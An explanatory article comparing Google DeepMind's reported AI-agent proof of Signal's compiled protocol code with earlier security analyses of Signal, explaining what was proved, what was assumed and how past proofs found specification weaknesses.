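# Google DeepMind's four-week proof of Signal's protocol code, compared with earlier verification work

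## What it means to prove a messaging protocol secure

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had proved security properties of compiled code from the encrypted messaging app Signal. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026) call the system AlphaProof Code in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*. The work took four weeks. 日本時事新聞's *グーグル、AIで暗号アプリ「Signal」の実装を数学的に証明 4週間で600万行超* (2026) reported the company's claim that such work had taken teams of experts years.

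Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property in every case the statement covers, whereas testing checks only the inputs somebody thought of. But the word "verified" is used for projects of very different sizes, so whether four weeks can be compared with "years" depends on what each team proved, about which object, and under which assumptions.

### How Signal starts a session and renews its keys

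Signal's protocol is a set of rules two phones follow to encrypt their messages so that nobody in between can read them, including Signal's servers. It dates from 2013, and other large messaging products have since adopted it. Connell and Schmidt write in *Signal Protocol and Post-Quantum Ratchets* (2025) that billions of people use it every day.

Both phones need to agree on the same secret key over a network that an eavesdropper may be recording. The classic method is a Diffie–Hellman exchange. Alice picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ, Bob picks b and sends gᵇ, and each raises the value they received to their own secret power, so both get gᵃᵇ. The eavesdropper has gᵃ and gᵇ, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute gᵃᵇ from them on an ordinary computer. Signal uses an elliptic-curve version, in which each public value takes only 32 bytes.

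A Signal session used to begin with X3DH (extended triple Diffie–Hellman), which combined several Diffie–Hellman exchanges, some involving the long-term keys that identify Alice and Bob, and hashed the results into one starting secret. A large enough quantum computer could break Diffie–Hellman, and someone could store traffic today to decrypt once such a computer exists. Signal's current method, PQXDH, therefore adds a secret from a key-encapsulation mechanism: one party publishes a key, the other uses it to wrap a random secret, and only the first can unwrap it. Braga's *PQXDH in Lean* describes both handshakes in terms of Diffie–Hellman, key encapsulation, a key derivation function (KDF) that turns several secrets into one key, and authenticated encryption, which hides a message and exposes any tampering.

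From then on the phones keep replacing their keys, by a method that Signal calls the Double Ratchet. With each message a phone hashes its current key into the next one and deletes the old one. Hashing is easy to do and infeasible to reverse. As replies go back and forth, the phones also run new Diffie–Hellman exchanges and mix in the results:

new key = KDF(old key, fresh secret)

### One conversation and four security properties

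Suppose Alice writes to Bob on Monday to arrange where to meet. On Tuesday an attacker, Mallory, takes Alice's phone for ten minutes, copies the keys on it and puts it back. Alice and Bob don't notice, and on Wednesday they keep writing to each other. Mallory has recorded all their encrypted traffic since Monday.

*Confidentiality* means that on Monday, when Mallory has only the recorded traffic, she learns nothing about the message's contents. *Authenticity* means that if Bob's phone shows a message as coming from Alice, then Alice's phone sent exactly that message.

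Tuesday's theft puts both at risk, and the other two properties limit the damage. *Forward secrecy* means that Mallory still cannot decrypt Monday's traffic, because the phone has deleted Monday's keys and the ratchet cannot be run backwards to recover them. (This property concerns only keys, so Mallory can still read Monday's message if the app displays it.) *Post-compromise security* means that Mallory can read and forge new messages only until Alice and Bob agree on a fresh secret that was not on the phone on Tuesday. After that, the stolen keys are useless. This recovery requires Mallory to stay passive during the exchange, since an attacker who uses the stolen keys to step in between the two phones can take part in it and learn every new key.

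That recovery depends on Diffie–Hellman. Connell and Schmidt point out that if Mallory had a quantum computer, she could work out each new secret from the traffic, and the session would never recover. In October 2025 Signal announced the Sparse Post Quantum Ratchet (SPQR) to fix this. SPQR repeatedly establishes new shared secrets with ML-KEM, a standard key-encapsulation mechanism. It runs beside the Double Ratchet, and a key derivation function mixes the keys from the two. Signal calls the combination the Triple Ratchet. To read a message, an attacker now has to break both the elliptic-curve cryptography and ML-KEM.

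This makes the protocol more complicated. An ML-KEM public key takes 1,184 bytes and the reply to it 1,088, so the phones send them in pieces attached to ordinary messages, with enough redundancy that lost pieces do no harm. Each phone therefore has to keep track of the stage it has reached. A proof about the running program has to account for all of this.

### Two models of an attacker

A proof that "no attacker can read the message" needs a mathematical account of what attackers can do. Cryptographers have two.

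In the symbolic model, messages are expressions. Encrypting a message m under a key k gives the expression enc(m, k), and the attacker may apply only the rules on a list, such as "from enc(m, k) and k, obtain m". The attacker controls the network and can intercept, replay and recombine messages, but learns nothing from enc(m, k) without k. A software tool searches for any sequence of moves that gives the attacker a secret. This is a good way to catch mistakes in how a protocol fits its parts together, such as a reply that could belong to two different conversations, but it misses faults in the parts themselves. For example, it would not detect a cipher that leaked the first half of every message, because no rule describes a partial leak.

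Much of this search is automatic. Symbolic Software (2026), which makes the teaching tool Verifpal, reported in February that Verifpal could verify a model of X3DH and the Double Ratchet within minutes, against an attacker who interferes with the traffic. It added that more powerful tools had handled models of this complexity for years. The achievement is much smaller than it sounds, because the model covers three messages, treats the cryptography as flawless and contains none of Signal's code.

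In the computational model, messages are strings of bits, and the attacker is any program that finishes in a feasible amount of time and may make random guesses. Security becomes a game. A referee tosses a coin and hands the attacker A either the real session key or a random string of the same length, and A has to tell which. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the measure of success is the distance from one half, which cryptographers call the advantage:

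Adv(A) = | Pr[A guesses correctly] − 1/2 |

A security theorem puts an upper bound on this number. In outline it looks like this:

Adv(A) ≤ n · Adv(B against Diffie–Hellman) + Adv(C against the KDF) + …

Here n grows with the number of sessions, and B and C are programs that use A as a component. If A did well against the protocol, B or C would do well against a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that the problem is hard, and for Diffie–Hellman this assumption fails once the attacker has a large quantum computer. Computational proofs account for probabilities and partial leaks, which symbolic proofs leave out, but they usually take more human work.

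Neither model, in its usual form, represents time or electricity use. A real phone takes measurable time and electricity to compute, and an attacker who measures them may learn something about a key. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (vpnlab.io editorial team, 2026) lists these side channels among the things the DeepMind proofs do not cover.

### Written design, source code and machine code

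Most proofs about protocols like Signal's concern the design as set out in a specification document. In *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol*, Cohn-Gordon, Cremers and colleagues (2019) also analysed the design, although they extracted their description of the abstract protocol from Signal's implementation.

Phones run programs, however, and "there is a big leap from an academic paper to code", as Connell and Schmidt put it. *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) describes two bugs that Signal had already fixed and that the DeepMind team put back into a test program. One caused the program to save an unsafe session state. The other broke the check of a public key when two parties reconnected. Mistakes like these can occur even when the design is sound, because a design document gives a check once,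 while a program may reach the same point by several routes and the programmer has to put the check on every one.

Proofs about source code close part of this gap. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes such work on the cryptographic library behind Windows and the Azure cloud service. The developers write the code in Rust, a language that rules out broad classes of memory errors, and then prove that it computes what a specification based on the published standard prescribes. This property, called functional correctness, does not guarantee security, because code can follow a standard exactly even if the standard fails to keep data secret. Showing that the standard is secure requires a separate proof.

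Phones do not run source code either. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, and compilers have bugs. A proof about the design therefore gives no guarantee about the compiled program, as Newzroom dot Africa's *AI agents produced machine-checked proofs that Signal's encryption code meets its security* (2026) notes in its report on the DeepMind work. Machine-level proofs already existed for smaller pieces of code. PQShield's *Formally verifying AVX2 rejection sampling for ML-KEM* discusses an implementation of ML-KEM in assembly language, the readable form of machine instructions, and reports a proof that the code matches its specification and correctly mitigates timing attacks. Proofs can therefore cover side channels if the theorem includes them.

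Each step down adds things to prove. In a design, the ratchet step above is one line, new key = KDF(old key, fresh secret). In source code, a function has to fetch the old key from storage, check that the incoming data has the right length, return an error if it does not, and overwrite the old key, all in an order that leaves nothing unsafe behind if the function stops halfway. In machine code, keys and messages are just numbers in registers and at memory addresses. The proof must then also show that the memory holding the key does not overlap the memory where the program is writing the message, and that each function returns to its caller. It also needs a mathematical model of the processor that defines the effect of every instruction. Antipov puts the program in the DeepMind project at about 140,000 instructions.

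In return, nobody has to trust the compiler, because the theorem is about the compiler's output. The theorem is also narrower, because it holds only for one build of one version on one type of processor. A new release requires new proofs, or at least rerunning the old ones.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write mathematical statements and proofs. A person states a theorem, and the proof can come from any source, including a mathematician, a search program or a language model. Lean's kernel, a small program that implements the rules of the logic and little else, then checks the proof and accepts or rejects it.

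A commenter on Schneier's blog post about the DeepMind result, *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026), asked who was going to read six million lines of Lean. Nobody has to read them to know that the proofs are valid, because Lean's kernel rejects a wrong step however plausible it looks and whoever wrote it. A sceptic still has to trust the kernel and any axioms that the proofs use, but Lean can list the axioms.

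The statement is another matter. Here is a complete piece of Lean:

```lean
def encrypt (key message : Nat) : Nat := message
def decrypt (key ciphertext : Nat) : Nat := ciphertext

theorem round_trip (key message : Nat) :
    decrypt key (encrypt key message) = message := rfl
```

The theorem states that decrypting an encrypted message gives back the message, for every key and every message (both are whole numbers here, which `Nat` stands for). The proof is the single word `rfl`, which means that the two sides compute to the same thing. The kernel accepts the proof because they do, and would reject it if the right-hand side were `message + 1`. But this cipher ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted. The kernel still accepts the proof because the theorem doesn't require the cipher to hide the message.

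A reader can spot the problem at once in five lines, but it is much harder to find in a long specification. For example, a theorem named "forward secrecy" is only about ordinary confidentiality if its definition of the attacker never lets the attacker obtain a key. Two assumptions hundreds of lines apart might also contradict each other. No situation satisfies both, so every conclusion follows from them, and the kernel will accept a proof that any program is secure, including the one above.

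People have to review the specifications, and in the DeepMind announcement that Schneier quotes, the company reported that human experts had reviewed every one. The model of the processor needs the same scrutiny, since a wrong entry for one instruction could make a true theorem irrelevant to real phones. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) counts about 26,000 trusted lines in the security specifications and machine model combined, compared with about 6.5 million lines of proof that the kernel could check.

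## What Google DeepMind proved about Signal and how the four weeks were spent

According to the anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026), about 18,000 of the 26,000 trusted lines set out Signal's security goals and the definitions behind them. The other 8,000 or so describe how the processor executes machine code. For example, an entry for the instruction `add x0, x1, x2` has to state that the processor adds the contents of registers x1 and x2, puts the result in x0, and wraps around if the sum is too large for the register. The 18,000 lines matter more for judging the announcement, because DeepMind can claim only what they express about Signal.

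### The program and its attacker

libsignal is a library, a collection of functions that does nothing until some other program calls it. On a phone, the Signal app makes the calls. DeepMind's researchers put a much smaller caller in the app's place, a command-line program that sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. EconoTimes calls it a harness, and the theorems concern the harness binary, the file of machine code that results from compiling this program together with libsignal.

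The researchers took version 0.105.4 of libsignal and a separate library that contains SPQR, and compiled them with the standard Rust compiler for Linux on AArch64, the 64-bit ARM design that nearly all phones use. *AlphaProof Code*, the technical paper on the project, describes the library's code as unmodified (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026). This is a strength, because rewriting the library to suit the prover would have made the work much easier, but the theorem would then have been about the rewritten version instead of the one people use.

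The verified instructions come from a command-line harness, while phones run the Android and iOS apps, whose builds contain different machine code. AI Founders' *Agenti DeepMindu napsali 6,5 milionu řádků důkazů pro Signal* (2026) therefore overstates the result when it describes the verified instructions as the ones that really run in phones. According to *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code*, the researchers expect their results to carry over to the apps only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. That expectation seems reasonable, but it is a judgement about the source code, and no theorem covers it.

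The attacker in the theorems is stronger than Mallory in the earlier example. Anoni.net reports that this attacker controls Signal's servers as well as the network, and can steal a person's long-term keys or the entire state of one party's program. Giving the attacker control of the servers is the right choice because Signal promises users that they don't need to trust the company.

### Which guarantees hold against which computers

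*DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports ten theorems, some in the computational model and some in the symbolic model. The choice of model matters most when quantum computers are involved.

The computational theorems cover PQXDH together with the Triple Ratchet. EconoTimes lists four properties: message confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security. All four hold against attackers with ordinary (classical) computers, under stated assumptions about the protocol's cryptographic functions. Post-compromise security also requires, as the design does, that Mallory stay passive during the next key update.

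The team also proved in the symbolic model that the secret from the opening handshake stays secret even from an attacker with a future quantum computer. Cryptographers usually represent such a computer by giving the symbolic attacker one more rule, "from gᵃ, obtain a". That rule lets the attacker break every Diffie–Hellman exchange, so the handshake's secrecy depends entirely on the key-encapsulation mechanism, which the symbolic model treats as perfect. As anoni.net points out, such a theorem gives no information about how well the actual bytes are protected.

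After Tuesday's theft, a theorem covers the recovery of Alice and Bob's conversation on Wednesday only if Mallory has an ordinary computer. Signal added SPQR in 2025 to provide that recovery against a quantum computer as well. According to anoni.net, DeepMind proved that the Triple Ratchet, which includes SPQR, is no weaker than the older Double Ratchet. That result is useful because SPQR adds its own state and messages, where new mistakes could occur. But the extra recovery that SPQR is meant to provide remains unproved. A reader of the paper's abstract could easily miss this, since Chaudhuri and colleagues name the Triple Ratchet and post-compromise security in a single sentence.

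AI Founders mentions two other missing properties. The first is post-quantum authentication, which could not be proved because PQXDH does not offer it. The protocol still relies on the difficulty of recovering a from gᵃ to establish who is talking to whom. The second is deniability, which would leave Bob unable to convince a third party that Alice wrote a particular message.

### What the theorems take for granted

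The harness binary contains the functions that encrypt and hash, but the proofs do not cover the code of these functions. Where the program calls one, the proof relies on a specification of what the function should return. It therefore assumes that the compiled function matches its specification and that a function with this specification is hard to break. Every proof about a protocol like this has to assume that the underlying problems are hard. But people have proved that compiled code matches its specification for smaller pieces of cryptographic code, and DeepMind's project did not include this step. If a compiler error made Signal's hash function return the same value every time, DeepMind's theorems would still be true, and Mallory could read the messages.

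Key generation is also outside the proof. Alice's secret number a protects her only if Mallory cannot guess it. If a faulty generator picked it from only a million possibilities, Mallory could compute gᵃ for each within minutes and find the one that matches the value Alice sent. The theorems assume the keys are good, so they cannot rule out such a fault.

Anoni.net reports that the theorems also assume that Alice and Bob hold each other's identity keys from the beginning, which excludes an attack at first contact. Alice's phone gets Bob's public identity key from Signal's server, which the attacker controls in these theorems, so the attacker could send her own key instead and pose as Bob from the start. In real life, Alice and Bob would have to check the keys themselves, for instance by comparing the codes that the app displays.

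The machine-code theorems apply only when each person uses a single device, so they don't cover Alice if she links a laptop to her phone. Side channels are out of scope, as are other secrets the program holds in memory. According to AI Founders, a general proof of memory safety (the absence of errors such as reading past the end of a buffer) is still to come. Rust's protection against such errors depends on the compiler, so it cannot replace a proof about the binary.

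The proof also leaves out a large part of Signal, including group chats, the servers and sealed sender, the mechanism that hides a sender's identity. AI Founders lists five modules of libsignal that have no part in the theorems: zkgroup, attest, account-keys, usernames and media. The proof doesn't cover the app around the library either, including the screen on which Alice reads her messages and the database that stores them.

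### Why "zero bugs" is wrong

The day after the announcement, Ganglani (2026), in *DeepMind AlphaProof Code*, objected to the idea that DeepMind had shown Signal's code to contain zero bugs. The objection is correct, partly because of the long list of exclusions. The other reason is that, even inside the harness binary, a proof of certain properties rules out only bugs "that would violate those properties", as Chaudhuri and colleagues write of formal verification in general. Users would call it a bug if the harness silently discarded every message, but that version would still satisfy all four message properties, since nobody can read or forge a message that never arrives.

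Some of the confusion probably comes from WIRED's correct statement, quoted by Schneier, that the analysis found no new vulnerabilities in the portions of the protocol it examined. The theorems cover only those portions, not the rest of Signal. Within them, the theorems provide considerably more assurance than an unsuccessful search would, because they rule out every attack of the specified kind, including attacks nobody has thought of.

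The technology site 9to5Mac, in a headline that *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists among its sources, went further and announced a proof that both Signal's and WhatsApp's encryption is secure. WhatsApp adopted the Signal protocol years ago, but it runs its own software, which DeepMind did not examine.

### From security goal to accepted proof

DeepMind's researchers and several AI models began by translating Signal's security goals into formal statements, and human experts reviewed every one. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the tool for this stage as a human-guided agent that writes specifications in Lean. People directed and approved the specifications, but models helped write them, so AI Founders is not quite right to credit the 26,000 trusted lines to people. The human review is very important because a plausible definition that is slightly too weak would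 pass every later check.

Signal's staff gave feedback on the methodology, according to *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), an article on a German smart-home site. That is less than reviewing the specifications line by line, but it gave people who know the protocol a chance to object to the approach.

A team of agents running on Gemini Carbon, one of Google's models, then wrote the proofs without the kind of human guidance the specification agent received. According to anoni.net, the researchers state that they did not write any lines of proof by hand.

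Every proof then had to pass a gatekeeper, mainly Lean's kernel, which checks the proof against the specification that people approved. AI Founders, drawing on an analysis by the site Developers Digest, describes two further precautions. The system replays each proof in a clean environment, so that nothing else an agent changed in its working session can make the proof pass. It also forbids two Lean commands, `sorry` and `native_decide`. `sorry` is a placeholder that lets a file compile with a proof step missing. `native_decide` settles a question by running compiled code and accepting the answer, so a proof that uses it depends on Lean's compiler as well as on the kernel. Both commands are legitimate while a person is developing a proof. But in 6.5 million lines written by agents, one leftover `sorry` in the wrong place could leave a theorem unproved, and no person was going to find it by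 reading.

Finally, the agents audited the finished work and marked the places a person should review again. In the passage Schneier quotes, DeepMind says these make up "just one percent of the codebase" and calls the result a massive time saving.

The passage does not define "codebase", so it is unclear what the one percent is a share of. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* takes the word to mean the 6.5 million lines of proof, while EconoTimes repeats it without interpretation. If "codebase" means the Lean code, the agents marked roughly 65,000 lines, two and a half times the number of trusted lines. In that case the experts must have looked at a good deal besides the specifications, perhaps at definitions and intermediate results inside the proofs. If it means Signal's own code, the figure would be far smaller, and the reviewers would have read the program instead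 of the mathematics about it. The Lean reading fits better because the sentence is about auditing the proof, but DeepMind's wording allows either.

Schock sums up the project by writing that people checked only about 1% of the code, which understates the human review. That 1% is separate from an earlier review, in which experts went through every specification before the agents proved anything. The specifications were the part that most needed human judgement.

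### Two old bugs put back

A specification can be so weak that any program satisfies it. To check whether theirs was, the researchers restored the two long-fixed bugs described earlier, the unsafe saved session and the broken key check, in an isolated copy of the code.

Reports differ on what happened next. In the WIRED passage that Schneier quotes, AlphaProof Code identified the flaws and showed that the protocol "could not be formally verified". A failure to find a proof would be weak evidence, because the prover might not have been good enough. EconoTimes reports the stronger result that, for each bug, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the program violates one of the symbolic security theorems. Anoni.net likewise writes that both versions were proven insecure.

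The logic of such a disproof is simple. In outline, a symbolic security theorem has this form:

for every run of the program: if the assumptions hold, the secret stays secret

To refute it, the agents have to establish the opposite:

there is a run of the program in which the assumptions hold and the attacker learns the secret

(For a theorem about authenticity, the last words would be "and Bob's phone accepts a message that Alice never sent".) The restored bugs made such runs possible, and the correct code does not, so the specifications can distinguish a flawed program from a sound one. The disproof may also rule out a problem raised in the previous section, that two assumptions might contradict each other and make every theorem true but empty. If the assumptions appear as conditions inside the theorem, as in the outline above, refuting it requires a run that satisfies all of them, and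 no such run could exist if they contradicted each other.

This is good evidence about the symbolic theorems concerned. It is much weaker evidence about the computational theorems, which cover the four message properties, because the restored bugs violated symbolic theorems. The team also used only two bugs, both of which it already knew and chose itself, so the test can't show what share of unknown flaws the specifications would exclude. Letting outsiders plant the bugs would make the test harder.

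### Three line counts and two head counts

DeepMind has published three figures for the length of the proof. The technical paper gives about 6.5 million lines, and Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives over six million. The announcement's short description for search engines and link previews gives "over three million lines". That doesn't strictly contradict the other two figures, but three million is less than half of the total, so the description is probably left over from an earlier draft. The paper's figure is the most precise, and anyone can check it against the Lean files, which DeepMind has put on GitHub.

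According to anoni.net, which cites the paper, five people completed the proof work in four weeks. AI Founders cites the technology news site The Register for the same two figures. The paper has nine authors, six at Google DeepMind and three elsewhere at Google. Both numbers can be right if the other four did different work that an author list normally credits, such as building the agents, modelling the processor or advising on the cryptography.

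AI Founders multiplies five people by four weeks to get no more than 20 person-weeks of human work. That is a fair estimate for the proof work alone, but it is not an upper limit for the whole project because it leaves out whatever the other four authors contributed and the time Signal's staff spent on feedback.

### What fits into four weeks

The reports also differ on which work took four weeks. Anoni.net, which follows the paper closely, gives that figure for "the proof work", EconoTimes for "the work", and *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* for "the whole project". WIRED described a proof-of-concept project that the researchers conducted in four weeks. If the four weeks cover the whole project, the researchers wrote and reviewed 18,000 lines of specifications and definitions in the same month that the agents proved the theorems. If they cover only the proof work,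 the specifications may have been ready when the month began. None of the reports breaks the time down by stage.

The structure of the paper suggests that the tools existed before the four weeks started. Chaudhuri and colleagues first present AlphaProof Code as a general framework with three components: an agent that writes specifications, an 8,000-line mathematical model of AArch64 machine code, and a team of prover agents. They then report the results of applying it to libsignal. The machine-code model was probably built earlier because it is useful for any program that runs on an AArch64 processor and is not specific to Signal. Gemini Carbon certainly took longer than a month to develop.

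According to AI Founders, WIRED reported that the four-week run built on earlier formal verification of Signal's protocol. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* adds that people did that earlier work without AI.

Google told WIRED that the approach is computationally demanding but declined to disclose what it had cost. Without that figure, the four weeks are hard to interpret, because the time taken depends on how many agents run at once. A large proof breaks up into thousands of smaller statements, and agents can work on many of them in parallel. A company with twice the hardware might finish in a little over half the time and pay about the same in total. DeepMind took four weeks with the computing power it chose to use, and a smaller organisation could not assume that it would get the same result in a month.

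Chaudhuri and colleagues write that formal verification was "historically too expensive for most software" and conclude that AI can make it practical for real systems. The project took five people four weeks, which supports that conclusion well on human labour. Judging the total expense would also require the cost of running the agents, which DeepMind does not report.

### Where the claim about years comes from

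The claim that such work used to take teams of experts years comes from DeepMind. Schock attributes it to the company but gives no basis for it and names no earlier project, team or number of years. The article went online less than five minutes after the announcement, on a page that discloses AI assistance with the text, so it is probably little more than a paraphrase of what DeepMind had written. 日本時事新聞 also reported the claim and attributed it to DeepMind.

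The unit is also unclear. "Years" could mean calendar years or person-years, which differ by a factor of ten for a team of ten.

EconoTimes and *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reported the four weeks but left out the comparison with earlier work. AI Founders compared the proof with seL4, a verified operating-system kernel that it says took roughly 20 person-years. It called the ratio breathtaking but warned that the comparison was imperfect, because DeepMind had earlier work on Signal to build on and had not disclosed its computing costs. Whether "years" is a fair description of the earlier work depends on what those projects proved and how many people worked on them.

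### What Signal and outside experts think

In DeepMind's announcement, Ehren Kret, Signal's chief technology officer, said that the work "gives us even greater confidence" that the code delivers on its privacy guarantees. AI Founders reports that he also called the translation of live code into valid Lean theorems a fundamental breakthrough. Few people are better placed than Kret to judge whether the specifications describe what Signal is meant to do. But his praise appeared in a partner's announcement of a project that makes Signal look good, and his careful phrase "even greater" suggests that he was already confident in the code.

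Named experts with no stake in the project have said little about it. In a post about the news, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote "This seems like a good thing" but offered no technical assessment of his own. The rest of the post quoted WIRED and DeepMind.

Swarat Chaudhuri, the paper's first author, told WIRED that the team still has "a long distance to go" before the method can cover all the world's software. DeepMind also acknowledged in its announcement that scaling up the techniques requires further research. The harness that took four weeks is a small program built around two components of one library, and the Signal app alone is much larger.

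## Earlier analyses of Signal's design

Researchers had been publishing proofs about Signal for ten years before DeepMind's announcement. Most of these proofs concern the protocol's design and are far shorter than a proof about a program. Some took weeks and others took years, but elapsed time is a poor guide to how much work people put in.

### Two proofs on paper

In October 2016, Katriel Cohn-Gordon, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Dowling, Luke Garratt and Douglas Stebila released the first version of *A Formal Security Analysis of the Signal Messaging Protocol*. Other researchers had studied the handshake of TextSecure, Signal's predecessor, but not the ratchet. The protocol had little documentation at the time, so the five authors worked it out from its code, mainly the Java version in the Android apps.

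Their proof uses the computational model and covers X3DH together with the Double Ratchet. The attacker controls the network, can steal many kinds of keys and internal states, and wins by distinguishing one message key from a random string. An attacker who could steal everything would always win, so they had to decide which combinations of thefts to rule out.

For the handshake they read the answer off a small graph. Bob's phone leaves public keys called prekeys on Signal's server, so that people can write to him while he is offline. In the simplest case the starting secret comes from three Diffie–Hellman exchanges:

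- Alice's identity key with Bob's prekey
- Alice's temporary key with Bob's identity key
- Alice's temporary key with Bob's prekey

Mallory needs the results of all three exchanges, and she can compute each one with either of its two private keys. Stealing both of Alice's keys or both of Bob's is therefore enough. No protocol could prevent that, because each phone must be able to compute the secret from its own keys. But Signal's design also lets her compute all three results with Alice's temporary key and Bob's prekey. Nothing authenticates the temporary key, so Mallory can generate one herself and then needs only Bob's prekey to pose as Alice to Bob. The authors excluded these three pairs and proved that the handshake withstands the other combinations, which establishes that Signal is as secure as its design permits.

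The argument is conventional. It starts with an attacker who wins a game, then changes the game in small steps, bounding how much each step can alter the attacker's chances, until nobody can win it. The authors did this for five kinds of message key and, within each kind, for the different pairs of Diffie–Hellman keys that Mallory might not have compromised. They found no major flaws.

The proof also simplifies Signal's design. It does not account for Signal's use of the same identity key for both Diffie–Hellman and signatures, and it moves some operations because Signal does not cleanly separate the key exchange from the messages that follow it.

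The journal version of October 2020 is 70 pages long, and other cryptographers check it by reading it. Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) write in *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet* that such proofs are very difficult to verify compared with proofs done by computer. This is partly an argument for their own method, but mistakes are easy to make in a long case analysis whose conditions refer to one another.

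The journal version appeared four years after the first version. A conference paper came out in 2017 and several revisions followed up to July 2019, so the four years reflect reviewing and rewriting as much as proving.

Alwen, Coretti and Dodis published a second pen-and-paper proof, *The Double Ratchet*, at the cryptography conference EUROCRYPT in 2019. Their 30-page conference paper leaves out the handshake and gives a new security definition for the ratchet. Cohn-Gordon and colleagues, whose own proof omits "immediate decryption", credit the paper with covering it. Immediate decryption means that Bob can read a message when it arrives, even if earlier ones are late. Cheval and colleagues, however, list the 2019 proof among those that leave out-of-order messages aside. Handling such messages is nearly the same feature as immediate decryption, since a phone that reads message 5 before message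 4 has to keep the key for message 4. The list therefore probably understates what Alwen and colleagues did.

### A machine-checked proof of the new handshake

When Signal replaced X3DH with PQXDH in 2023, the proofs about the old handshake no longer covered the whole design. *An Analysis of Signal's PQXDH* (Bhargavan, Jacomme and colleagues, 2023) examined the new handshake with two programs. The paper had four authors, from the French research institute Inria, the company Cryspen and Signal. Rolfe Schmidt, the author from Signal, had also co-written the PQXDH specification.

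ProVerif works in the symbolic model and, for a protocol of this size, runs without help until it finds an attack or proves a theorem. CryptoVerif works in the computational model and produces the same kind of step-by-step argument as the 2016 proof, but the machine checks every step. A person has to guide CryptoVerif, as Schmidt, Bhargavan and colleagues note in the slides for their talk *An Analysis of Signal Messenger's PQXDH*.

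The models allow any number of phones and let the attacker control the server. The attacker can also steal identity keys and may at some point gain a quantum computer. Each conversation consists of a single message from Alice to Bob.

The analysis found no serious fault in the design, but the written specification allowed several things it should have forbidden. Bob's phone uploads both elliptic-curve prekeys and keys for the key-encapsulation mechanism (KEM) to the server, and signs them with the same identity key. The specification did not require the two types to look different, so a malicious server could send Alice a curve prekey where her phone expects a KEM key. Because the signature is genuine, her phone accepts the key and uses it to wrap a secret, although the key was not designed for that. The attacker can probably guess the result, and the protection against quantum computers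 is lost. Sending a KEM key in place of a curve prekey is worse, because it weakens three of the four Diffie–Hellman exchanges. Adding even a secure KEM would therefore have weakened a protocol that was secure without it.

Another attack needs one stolen KEM key, which we can call K1:

1. Mallory, who controls the server, gives Alice K1 as Bob's current key.
2. Alice wraps a secret for K1. Mallory unwraps it with the stolen private key.
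3. Mallory wraps the same secret again for K2, a different key of Bob's that nobody has stolen, and passes it on.
4. Bob unwraps it with K2. He and Alice now share a secret, and neither notices anything.

Mallory can repeat this with everyone who writes to Bob, even after Bob has deleted K1. She still needs a quantum computer to read the messages, but the KEM is included only to protect against attackers who have one. The standard definition of a secure KEM does not exclude this trick, so a proof that assumes only that definition cannot succeed.

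Signal's app was safe from both attacks. Its curve keys and KEM keys have different lengths and begin with a byte that identifies the type. Signal's KEM, Kyber, mixes Bob's public key into the secret, so Mallory cannot rewrap a secret from K1 for K2. An app that followed the same specification but used a different KEM might have been vulnerable.

One of the attacks that ProVerif reported was false, because the first model left out a label that the real protocol feeds into its key derivation function. Without the label, ProVerif found ways to mix up X3DH and PQXDH sessions. Such omissions can also hide real attacks.

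Signal revised the specification in response. The new version requires encodings that cannot overlap, states which security properties the authenticated encryption must have, and requires Alice's phone to bind the KEM key to the first message if the KEM does not do so itself. For this version, the authors used both programs to prove secrecy and authentication, and to prove that someone who records traffic today cannot decrypt it later with a quantum computer. They called this the first machine-checked post-quantum security proof of a real-world cryptographic protocol.

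Some gaps remained. Bob's phone deletes a one-time KEM key after use but keeps a "last-resort" key for longer, and the authors pointed out that Alice cannot tell which kind she has received. She may therefore expect stronger forward secrecy than she gets. The third revision of *The PQXDH Key Agreement Protocol* (Kret and Schmidt, 2023) requires only that Bob be able to tell the two apart. His phone still signs both in the same format, so Alice still cannot distinguish them. The gap concerning reuse of the identity key also remained from 2016. The CryptoVerif proof again assumes separate keys for signatures and Diffie–Hellman, and Kret and Schmidt acknowledge that both X3DH and PQXDH still need a full proof without this assumption.

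### What happened in 31 days

Signal announced PQXDH on 19 September 2023, in Ehren Kret's post *Quantum Resistance and the Signal Protocol*. The analysts published their account on 20 October, 31 days later. By then they had built the models, found the problems, agreed on changes with Signal and proved the revised version secure. They called it remarkable that the tools had made this possible for PQXDH "within a month of its publication".

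The analysis built on work done before 19 September. Kret's post thanks Bhargavan for contributing to the PQXDH whitepaper, so he knew the design beforehand, and Schmidt had helped to write the whitepaper. The specification is dated 24 May 2023, almost four months before the announcement. The analysts also used an earlier CryptoVerif model of TextSecure's handshake by Bruno Blanchet, and CryptoVerif had only recently gained support for quantum attackers. The 31 days between the two public posts do not show how many days the four analysts worked or when they began.

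Peer review took much longer than the analysis. *Formal verification of the PQXDH Post-Quantum key agreement protocol* appeared in August 2024, ten months after the online account. It formally defines the KEM property missing from the standard definition and proves that Kyber has it. The delay hardly mattered to Signal's users because the specification had changed the previous autumn.

### Proving that the ratchet recovers

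The ratchet is much harder for a program to analyse than the handshake. A handshake ends after a message or two, whereas a ratchet can run forever, and every key depends on the one before it. On its own, ProVerif follows this chain backwards without end. Cheval and colleagues made it use induction instead, so that it assumes a property holds for a phone's state at one moment and proves it for the next.

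This works only if ProVerif has enough facts about the states. For example, it needs the fact that two states of the same phone with the same sending key also have the same root key, from which the ratchet derives all other keys. The three authors had to find such facts and put them in a form that ProVerif could prove and use. They wrote 16 auxiliary theorems, some of which combine several facts. With these, ProVerif completed the proofs automatically.

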